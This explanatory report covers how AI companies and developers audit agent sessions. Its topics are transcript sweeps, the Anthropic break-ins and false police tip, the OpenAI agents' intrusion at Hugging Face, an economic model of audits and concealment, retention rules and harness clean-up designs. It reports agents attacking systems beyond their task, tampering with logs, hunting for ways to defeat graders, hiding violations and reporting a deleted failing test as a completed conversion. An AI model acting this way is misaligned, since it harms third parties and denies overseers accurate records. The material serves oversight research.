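1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and escalated the serious cases.

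This sweep found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic already knew about all four, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that the sweep discovered them. Finding them again was a small test of the sweep. If a search detects a share r of such incidents, independently of one another, it finds all four known cases with probability r⁴. A search that detects 80% would pass this test 41% of the time, and one that detects half would pass 6% of the time. The result makes a very poor search unlikely but does not rule out several missed incidents. Undiscovered cases may also be harder to find than the known ones.

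The first stage can only flag transcripts that contain a recognisable sign of internet access. It could miss a script that connected to an outside service if the script printed nothing and its text never appeared in the transcript.

The Next Web adds that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. For a closer reading, METR's investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits on about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that rate, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion. METR's transcripts were exceptionally long and its investigators analysed them repeatedly, so this isn't an estimate of Anthropic's costs. But it suggests that a company can examine only a small part of its archive in that much depth.

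### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched the description in the case. Anthropic was using the model to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

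Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude had left the name and contact fields empty, so the department had no obvious way to identify the sender. The police system had flagged the message as spam, so it never reached investigators.

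*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports, based on police statements, that Anthropic discovered the tip in an internal review, then shut down the process that had produced it and added a validation step for future tests. The police found no sign of a breach.

This discovery came 19 days after Anthropic published the results of its sweep of 481 million transcripts. The two findings are consistent, because the sweep ruled out further incidents of similar severity to the break-ins, as far as it could detect them, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats the tip as significantly less severe. That report also covers cases where Claude worked around access restrictions, and some of the affected websites belonged to government agencies.

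A reviewer looking for break-ins has little reason to flag a form that an agent submitted in the normal way on a public website. To find it, someone would have to search the same transcripts for a different kind of action, such as a false statement to a stranger. Whether a search finds any problems therefore depends on what the reviewers were looking for as well as which transcripts they covered.

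### Comparing the delays

Each delay in the table runs from the agent's action to when the company recognized what the agent had done. Each case is also classified under one of the four ways an audit trail can fail.

| Case | Action | Recognition | Delay | How the company's audit failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, notes in the store | 12 May | About 26 May by an internal team; 20 July as part of the wider incident | About 14 days; 69 days | Record unread, and later not acted on |
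| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Record unread |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | Record unread |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 182 to 242 days | Record unread, as the first search left it out |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Record unread |

The audit failed differently for the recipients, Hugging Face and the police, because each had evidence of what had happened but nothing that linked it to the session responsible.

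The notes in the store do not fit the category perfectly, because OpenAI's staff had seen some of the evidence by late May. On 27 June, responders identified the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. From then on, the problem was judgement and communication within the company. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

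OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after studying the incident in detail. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

All the company-side failures in the table involve unread records, but other causes may be more common, because a transcript search can only find cases whose transcripts exist. If nobody recorded an action, or a retention rule deleted the record, the case would not appear in the table. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, so the longest delays are the most likely to be missing.

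### What outside investigators could check

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the July incident. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the notes from May and the activity on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The early dates in the timeline therefore come only from OpenAI's account.

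The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for terms connected with known steps of the intrusion. That search could miss runs that did something nobody had yet identified. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts that contained the location of the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set. This selection was broader but could leave out agents that had used only other channels, such as a board that agents had set up five hours before the main one.

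METR's investigators could check the transcripts for gaps because the package store was a separate record. OpenAI gave them a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They drew a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because most transcripts were missing some of the agent's actions. Resets of the agents' working environments explained part of this loss.

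The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions, which limits how precisely anyone can say which agent did something first. The investigators reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages and found no successful attempt, but they could not rule one out. A tamper-evident log with a separate copy of its latest hash might have shown whether any attempt succeeded. Parts of about 7% of the transcripts had been falsified, apparently as small tests, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

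### Analysis by unreliable agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

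The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful code change with a misleading description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used for the analysis, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found no instance of it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They expect that some errors remain, but say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

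Anthropic tested whether new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July. One type of monitor, which read the model's reasoning after the run, missed the case of the harmful package. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the run as causing no real harm.

Anthropic's own staff had made a similar mistake. In July, they reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, they withdrew that explanation and said they should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements. They now think Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

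One of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been. A search could similarly review the actions and results twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it, and investigate any case where the two reviews disagree.

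### Effects and rates beyond the archive

A transcript can show that an agent submitted a form, but not what happened to the form afterwards. Anthropic learned only from the police that the tip had gone to spam, and Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI establish the cause of the intrusion. If the affected organisation hasn't noticed anything or has already deleted its logs, the AI company may never learn the full effect of a run, even with a perfect transcript.

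These searches also cannot show how often ordinary agent use leaves unnoticed effects. Six affected runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven among 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic searched many more transcripts of other kinds. Neither rate applies to someone asking an agent to repair a website, because in the break-ins Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards that its released products use.

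The figures give little information even about Anthropic's internal use. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs. He also wrote that Anthropic's reply did not address his earlier question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container.

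## How long records last, who may read them, and whether audits deter

The AI companies could still search months-old transcripts. On an ordinary developer's machine, the transcript of a January session would probably be gone by March, while a cron job from the same session could still be running.

If an artifact outlasts the record of how it was made, an audit after the record is gone can find the artifact but may not be able to tell what created it. Suppose a session schedules a job that runs for a year, and someone is equally likely to ask about it on any day of that year. A transcript kept for 30 days would be available for about 8% of those questions, and one kept for six months would be available for about half. If a company reviews its agents' work every 90 days and keeps transcripts for 30, two thirds of the sessions have no transcript by the time of the review.

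### Default retention periods

Agents commonly keep session records for 30 days by default. Anthropic applies this default to Claude Code's transcripts on the user's machine, and Google's *Session management* gives the same period for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI. When Gemini CLI deletes a session, it also deletes the session's plans, tool outputs and activity logs.

For people signed in to ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps Codex chats in the account until the user deletes them. Session files on the user's machine also seem to have no age limit. The blog post *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026) describes a background program that compresses old files and leaves deletion to the user.

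| Record | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's machine | 30 days |
| The same, for sessions started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork | No age limit in recent versions |
| Claude Code data on Anthropic's servers, commercial customers | 30 days, or none under a zero-retention agreement |
| Gemini CLI sessions | 30 days |
| Codex chats in a ChatGPT account | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
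| Codex session files on the user's machine | Until the user deletes them |

OpenClaw's short-lived runtime logs caused trouble for forensic examiners. OpenClaw now keeps the transcripts of deleted sessions with no age limit, though a disk budget still applies.

Users can set Claude Code to keep transcripts for any period from one day upwards, or to write none. The clean-up pauses when Claude Code can't determine which period applies, for example because a settings file is damaged. An auditor should therefore check the disk before assuming that an old transcript is gone.

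Claude Code's clean-up doesn't delete memory files, so a false note in one can outlive the transcript that would have shown where it came from. The clean-up deletes the scratchpad, a directory for a session's temporary files, together with the transcript, which is more sensible. Nothing similar connects a transcript to a cron job or to a changed setting in the home directory.

A copy of the log on another machine can outlast the local files. Codex can export its events to another machine, including each tool approval and a snippet of each result, but according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* the export is off by default. It also omits the text of the user's prompts unless someone separately turns on prompt logging, so the copy may show what the agent did but not what the user asked for.

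### When audits deter

Audits might also change what agents do. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) treats this as a problem in the economics of law enforcement. In its model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one and, if it picks the unauthorised one, how much effort to put into hiding it. The company that runs the agent audits at random and decides how heavily to penalise what it finds.

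A simplified version needs five quantities. The violation is worth g to the agent, hiding it at level c costs k(c), and the company audits a share p of runs. An audit reveals the violation with probability d(c), and the agent then loses S. If the authorised action is worth zero, the agent violates when, for some level of hiding,

g − k(c) − p × d(c) × S > 0

To deter the agent, the company has to make p at least as large as (g − k(c)) / (d(c) × S) at every level of hiding. The minimum p is therefore the largest value of this expression, which often occurs when the violation is well hidden.

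Here is an invented case with a penalty of 50 and three ways to act:

| What the agent does after the violation | Cost to the agent | Chance that an audit reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 90% |
| Edits the command history | 2 | 40% |
| Also moves the work to a poorly logged system | 6 | 10% |

One agent would gain 3 from the violation and another would gain 10. Each picks whatever pays best:

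| Runs audited | Agent that gains 3 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | Complies | Edits the history | 4% |
| 30% | Complies | Hides thoroughly | 3% |
| 85% | Complies | Complies | No violation to catch |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 30% stops the first agent but makes the second harder to catch. A company that saw fewer violations in its audit reports could not tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour. Gans and Holden also show that an agent that keeps violating can then do more harm to third parties, because hiding its violations may involve tampering with other systems.

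Auditing 85% of runs is expensive. With a heavier penalty, the company can audit fewer runs, and it can choose the size of the penalty because it writes the agent's training objective. With a penalty of 5,000, auditing 1% of runs deters both agents. Courts can't raise penalties this freely for people, who have limited wealth and can refuse a job that carries ruinous fines.

The result depends on three conditions:

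1. The evidence survives. Suppose the second agent could erase all trace for a cost of 9. It would still gain 1, whatever the penalty and however many runs the company audited. The company would have to make erasure cost more than 10 or make the violation less attractive. Two points of credit for stopping honestly would be enough here, at the heavier penalty and 1% auditing.
2. The agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming. If it could learn this for a cost of 0.5, it would comply in audited runs and violate in the rest. Only auditing at least 95% of runs would make that not worth the cost, and a heavier penalty would not lower the figure.
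3. The penalty can exceed the reward. If a caught agent merely loses its 10 points, then on a task with no legitimate solution an open attempt earns 1 point on average even when the company audits every run. Stopping earns nothing.

The retention period affects the first condition. If an artifact causes no trouble until day 40 and the transcript expires on day 30, the agent doesn't need to erase anything, so concealment in the model takes no effort.

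Gans and Holden find a further difficulty after a violation. A company that wants an agent to confess must treat confession leniently, but the prospect of leniency weakens deterrence beforehand. A heavy penalty for continuing after a violation can resolve this if continuing without leaving evidence is hard enough for the agent.

### Whether AI agents respond as modelled

Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that these are predictions from a theory. Nobody has tested them on deployed agents. The theory assumes that an agent weighs gains against penalties, which is doubtful. A penalty is a number in a training objective, and Gans and Holden accept that a nominal penalty might not change which action the agent prefers.

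The July intrusion at Hugging Face gives some support to the part of the theory about concealment. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and many kept attacking other systems in search of ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader did not make this check. The prospect of oversight therefore changed the agents' behaviour, mostly for the worse, but the case differs from the model because these agents misjudged the odds of being checked, which the model assumes an agent knows.

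Agents' beliefs about their odds of being caught can also change during a run. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident as a large group of interacting agents, suggests that agents who watch others attack for days without consequence would come to expect that they won't be caught either. Deterrence would then fade unless the company sometimes caught an agent where others could see it.

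The two papers disagree about what went wrong in July. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* blames a combination of agents that expected scrutiny, infrastructure they could reach and a lack of detection, and its main remedy is to put the record out of the agents' reach. Gans and Holden think the evidence of the main violation survived the observed attempts to tamper with it, and they blame the small penalty and a grader fixed in advance. METR's investigators found no successful edits to the message board but could not rule them out, so both explanations remain possible. Moving the logs out of the agents' reach is sensible on either account, but if Gans and Holden are right, it would not have been enough, because an agent with an impossible task would still have had nothing to lose.

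Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that an agent deliberates. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so if a monitor misses some cheating, penalizing what it catches can let the rest spread. In his model, the penalty restores honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, hidden cheating replaces open cheating whenever hiding reduces the reward by less than the penalty would and still earns more than honest work. The alternatives of withdrawing the reward for cheating and rewarding an honest report that the task cannot be solved don't always have this effect.

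This theory does not apply to a forgotten preview server. The agent gained nothing by leaving it running, so no audit rate would have deterred it, though an audit might have found the server. The theory would become relevant if a developer penalised every leftover process that a scan found after a training run. Agents might then learn to stop their servers, or to start them in ways the scan misses. Rewarding agents during training for listing what is still running would be safer, as long as someone checks the lists.

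The amount of deliberate evasion in ordinary sessions is uncertain. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce, and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% and severe overstatement of success in another 2% or so. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, mentioned this in its reasoning, and then reported the conversion as complete. A reader of the transcript could catch this, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after thirty days by default.

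Reviewers' time is also limited. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a study of regulators and firms, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) find that better detection can create a backlog instead of deterring violations when people must review each flagged case. If 200 of 10,000 sessions contain evasion, a monitor that catches all 200 but also flags 5% of the rest produces 690 cases. A team that can read 100 of those cases would reach about 29 of the sessions with evasion.

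### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants, judge creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The requirement would normally cover an agent that ranks job applications, but not a coding agent that repairs a shop's website.

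Three articles set out the duty:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep those logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
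- Article 26 places the same six-month minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work.

Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under the organisation's control. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override the six-month retention period. Financial firms keep the logs under their sector's rules.

The duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

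Even then, the Act will leave large gaps for anyone tracing an artifact. Article 12 prescribes specific log fields, such as the times of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a log could meet the Act's purposes without listing the forty files that a script rewrote. A provider must also keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after putting it on the market, but logs may be deleted sooner, so an auditor in year three might have a full description of the system but no record of what it did.

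Technical standards are meant to fill in such details. In 2025, ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI systems in general. The closest thing to a shared format for agents is OpenTelemetry's conventions, which are voluntary and have the gaps already described for detached processes and for sessions in different tools.

### Who outside the company can see the logs

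Under the AI Act, a national authority that gives its reasons can demand a high-risk system's logs from the provider. Individual members of the US Congress cannot compel a company to answer, because only a chamber or its committees can issue a subpoena. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins during its tests. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asked the company to release the logs publicly and answer 17 questions within two weeks.

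Outsiders might want the records themselves so they can check a company's explanation of its models' behavior. Anthropic had explained its models' behavior by saying they believed the internet was simulated. The members asked whether Anthropic had tested this explanation with anything other than the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September.

By then Anthropic had replied without releasing the logs. In his second letter, Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance about its production safeguards without the logs. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and whose job it was to read them. Network logs would be a useful check on the transcripts, since a script that printed nothing could still have left a record of its connections. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

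Publishing such logs in full could expose working attack methods, passwords and data belonging to the organisations that the agents broke into. Giving access to a few independent evaluators instead avoids much of this risk, but the public must then rely on the evaluators' judgement and on the terms the company sets.

Evaluators also need the capacity to read the records they receive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's team at OpenAI repeatedly had to ask for a higher limit on its use of AI models, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The company under investigation therefore controlled both what the investigators saw and how fast they could work.

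A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company before anything goes wrong. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that these evaluators test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of agents and would detect an agent running without authorisation. The first pilot is with OpenAI. OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors, announced in November, let them publish independently but allow the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays. An evaluator testing the coverage claim could have found the unmonitored evaluations at Anthropic months earlier, if Anthropic had granted the necessary access.

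### Privacy against longer retention

Anthropic suggests that Claude Code users shorten the retention period for transcripts to reduce exposure, even though keeping them longer is the obvious way to avoid losing records. The transcripts are unencrypted and include any password that a command prints. Keeping them for 180 days instead of 30 would give a thief six times as many to search.

Some users also want records kept for less time. In *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people ask for a way to permanently delete old sessions. Their request is reasonable, because a developer's sessions can contain unreleased code and customers' details, and most will never be audited.

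Where transcripts contain personal data, EU data protection law requires an organisation to collect no more than its purpose needs and keep it no longer than necessary, but doesn't set a number of days. An organisation that needs to trace changes to its payment system for twelve months has a much stronger justification for keeping transcripts than one that keeps every conversation for years in case it wants them one day.

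An organisation can keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. A short entry with the session, command, time, process and file hashes reveals far less than a transcript, if the software strips passwords from the command. Kept for a year, such entries would identify the session behind most leftovers, but not explain why it left them. In the stale-prices case, the entry would show that Monday's session had changed `cache_seconds`, but not the supplier's refusals that prompted the change.

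Full transcripts are therefore worth keeping longer for the few sessions that create something lasting, such as a scheduled job or a changed setting outside the project. The organisation could delete each of these transcripts once whatever the session created is gone, and let all other transcripts expire after thirty days.

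## Designs that end, list or isolate what a session starts

If sessions left less behind, there would be less to explain and fewer records to keep. A harness can stop what a session started, list it for the next session, or confine the session to a disposable machine or set of files. These methods can work for processes and files, but they can't take back an email that a session has already sent.

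### Stopping a task without stopping its process

The simplest remedy is a stop command, but it doesn't always work. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues tested how three coding agents control background tasks, with five runs each:

- Claude Code 2.1.289 reported that it had stopped the task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running with init as its new parent.
- Codex 0.160.0 stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session.
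- Gemini CLI 0.62.0 could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its IDs referred to a wrapper shell, not the program itself.

Each result was the same in all five runs, but the true rate could still be as low as 57%, and newer versions may behave differently. Claude Code's result is worse than an ordinary failure because the harness deleted its entry for the task but left the process running. A later session that checked only the list would not find the process.

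CLI Agent Spec proposes that a tool put its child processes in their own process group and signal the whole group when it exits. The tool would also write the children's process IDs to a session file, and declare a clean-up command and a maximum lifetime. The proposal is untested, and its sample code would fail as printed because it requests a new process session twice, and the second request fails on Linux. The signal would also miss any child that starts its own group. According to the guide, if a tool declares nothing, an agent cannot reliably track the children and can only look for leftover lock files.

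Killing a whole control group is more thorough. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a paper on agents' resource use, notes that Linux can end every process in a group and its subgroups at once, even while some are starting new ones. Programs started with `nohup` or `setsid` stay in the group, so this would stop Monday's preview server if the harness had given the session its own group. It would miss a job that cron starts later, and normally a Docker container too, because Docker's own service starts the container's processes. It would not undo changes to files or settings. The mechanism is well established, but there seems to be no published count of how many leftovers it removes from real agent sessions.

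### Actions that arrive after the stop

A cancelled run can still act if one of its tools is slow to finish. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate between an agent and the systems it acts on. Once a user cancels a run, the gate drops the run's actions awaiting approval and blocks any later ones, though a tool may keep computing. The gate can't stop actions that bypass it, such as those of a shell script that contacts a service directly.

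Builders also have to decide what Stop should do to running work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) says that killing the process group is clean but loses partial work, and that letting background work continue is acceptable if the harness tells the model. Joshi checked his own harness, Crewroom, against a 30-item list. It met 11 items and failed 14, and the other 5 were untested. It failed the item on stopping, although it passed a scripted test of the core rule that no new tool or request may start after a stop. Joshi also describes a case where a task list would miss a running command. If the connection drops partway through a model's reply, a command that the reply had already started can keep running under an ID the model never received.

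*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a fuller shutdown, in which the system cancels outstanding requests, revokes access tokens, closes connections and saves a final audit record. If it cannot cancel a request, it records a plan for dealing with the effect. *AgentEvolver* (2026) keeps the identities of any remaining agent processes visible, along with any errors, if clean-up misses its deadline. That rule would have reduced the harm done by Claude Code's stop command.

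### Leases for jobs and credentials

A lease is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. Suppose a supervisor stops any process whose lease has run out, and the harness renews each lease at regular intervals while the session is open. If a lease lasts L minutes and the harness renews it every r minutes, a process outlives its session by

between L − r and L minutes

With a one-hour lease and renewals every ten minutes, Monday's server would have stopped 50 to 60 minutes after the developer quit. This works even if the harness crashes, because nothing has to detect the end of the session. But a lost network connection can also interrupt renewals and end work that someone still wants. A shorter lease removes leftovers sooner but makes this more likely.

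The service that accepts a credential enforces its expiry date, so the lease works even if nobody can find every copy of the key. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports figures from Arrakis Security, a security company that examined thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. About 19% used keys or tokens that never expire. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that required no authentication.

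These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, and an agent that runs once a quarter looks dormant after 60 days. But the company plausibly explains that nobody removes an unused agent because "in most companies nobody owns it". A key with an expiry date stops working even if nobody owns the agent, although expiry doesn't reverse anything that someone has already done with the key.

### A register that the next session reads

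Li and colleagues found no unified register of long-running tasks in the agents they studied, and no common way to shut them down. A register could be a simple file that the harness updates whenever a session starts or changes something that may outlast it. These are two invented entries for Monday:

```
mon-41/1  process 25647, started Mon 15:12:07, port 8000
          owner: Ana    purpose: preview of the price page
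          expires: Tue 18:00    then: stop the process
mon-41/2  ~/.config/shop/config.toml, cache_seconds 0 -> 86400
          owner: Ana    purpose: supplier refuses frequent requests
          expires: Tue 18:00    then: ask the owner
```

The harness should write each entry before it runs the command. If it crashes between the two steps, the register lists a process that doesn't exist, which the next session can quickly check. If it ran the command first, a crash could leave a process that the register doesn't list. Databases use the same technique to recover from crashes, and Li and colleagues recommend it for agents. Joshi's harness logs side effects before they happen, and this was one of the items it met.

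A register still omits anything that wasn't declared to the harness, such as a file watcher started by a tool. The harness could catch many of these omissions by comparing the register with the processes in the session's control group when the session ends. This would show which processes had no entry, but not why they were there.

Existing screens cover less. Claude Code's agent view, which Anthropic describes as a research preview, lists background sessions from all of a user's projects. It omits interactive sessions open in other terminals and doesn't give subagents separate rows. It also doesn't list what each session created, so a session can appear under "Completed" while a server it started is still running. The one-line summary in each row comes from the session's own output or from a small model, not from inspecting the machine. Anthropic's documentation includes no data on how many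 leftovers users find this way.

Someone using the list can also repeat an old action by accident. If Claude Code's clean-up has deleted a stopped session's conversation, the command `claude respawn` runs the session's original prompt again. If that prompt asked for a bulk import, the second run could import everything again.

### Work that was meant to continue

Automatic clean-up can stop something that people still need, because the operating system can't distinguish an abandoned server from one that a colleague is testing overnight. Claude Code's supervisor treats inactivity as a sign that a background session is no longer needed. It stops the session's process after the session has been finished or waiting for a message for about an hour with nobody attached, but leaves it running if a subagent is still running or a scheduled task is pending. A user can also pin a session to keep its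 process running. A pin shows that somebody wanted the session but doesn't record why or for how long, so a forgotten pin can keep a process running after it is no longer needed.

The clean-up program can make better decisions when a register lists the owner, purpose and expiry date. It leaves a process alone until the expiry date, then contacts the owner and stops the process if nobody answers. Settings need more caution because restoring an old value can break something that now depends on the new one, so the second entry above includes an instruction to ask first.

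A process with no entry can be frozen instead of killed. *AgentCgroup* notes that Linux can freeze every process in a control group until someone unfreezes the group. A frozen server keeps its memory and open files, so an owner can still claim it and an examiner can still inspect it. It also keeps its network port, so it may prevent the next session from using that port.

### A new machine for each session

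Running each session in its own container or virtual machine makes clean-up much simpler. Deleting the container or machine removes its processes, scheduled jobs and any settings changed inside it, even those nobody had listed. *Planarian* (2026) uses a container as the boundary of an agent's local state. Directories shared with the host and changes in outside systems are outside that boundary.

Most projects need some storage that outlasts a session, so developers mount a persistent directory into each new machine. Whatever one session leaves there appears in the next. A directory that holds the whole project can carry over old caches, git hooks and abandoned drafts along with the code. A smaller directory for finished outputs carries over less, but anything the agent doesn't save there is lost.

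### The machine that disappeared during an import

Disposing of a machine can also destroy the only evidence of what happened on it. A user called durden reported an example in *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared, VM reset/replaced*, a thread on Cursor's forum. In June 2026, durden's cloud agent was running a script to import data in bulk through an API. After about an hour, Cursor lost the virtual machine and replaced it with one built from a saved snapshot of the environment. Cursor restored the conversation automatically, so the agent continued without detecting the change. The running import, the terminal sessions with their logs and all uncommitted files were lost.

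On 6 July, Cursor replaced the machine twice. Staff explained that the first machine was "cleaned up on our side mid-session" that morning. A few hours later its replacement stopped responding, and Cursor replaced it after about 30 minutes of failed retries. Both times, the conversation and the committed code survived, but the import's output files were lost.

Although the fresh machine was clean, any records the script had already sent through the API presumably remained in the receiving system. The log that would have shown how far the import had got no longer existed, so to resume safely, someone would have had to check which records had arrived.

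Before deleting a machine, the harness should copy the evidence elsewhere, including at least the transcript, program logs, process list, scheduled jobs and a list of changed files. It should delete the machine only after the copy has succeeded. This preserves the evidence when the deletion is planned, but a machine can also fail without warning, so the harness also has to send logs to outside storage as programs write them. The agent should be able to add to that storage but not delete from it.

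Cursor's staff advised durden to commit and push often, save progress so that an import can resume, and avoid relying on detached processes. Committing and pushing often is reasonable for code, but an import log may contain customers' details that do not belong in a repository. Cursor was also working on preserving outputs when it rebuilds a machine.

### Snapshots of files and processes

A snapshot saves a machine's state so that someone can return to it. Many methods save only files, so a process that keeps running after the files go back to an earlier version still has the later contents in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves files and processes together. The table shows the paper's comparison, with ranges for general methods and averages for the last three rows.

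| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores running processes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | No |
| Copying the directory | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | No |
| Docker commit and restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | No |
| E2B virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes |
| CubeSandbox virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes |
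| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. They designed DeltaBox for agents that try many solutions and constantly go back to earlier states. In that kind of work, saving and restoring took 39 to 51% of the total time with the other systems and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. Even a second is acceptable for one snapshot at the end of a session, so speed is no longer a good reason not to take one.

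Saving storage is a better reason to delete data, but it can also remove evidence. DeltaBox deletes snapshots that its search can no longer use, although an auditor might want to examine those abandoned attempts.

### File changes that wait for approval

Another design keeps an agent's changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% affected files outside the project. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Like the bug reports about leftover processes, these cases don't measure how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

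They then built YoloFS, a file system that works in four steps:

1. The agent's commands run on a view of the whole disk, and YoloFS stores any changed file separately from the original.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent cannot accept its own.

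This covers file changes that `git status` and Claude Code's checkpoints miss, so all forty files that `migrate.sh` rewrote would appear in the review.

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the damage took effect in 10 tasks. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed it in 8. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code and a program simulated the user, so the test doesn't show whether a busy person would spot one bad deletion among thousands of changes.

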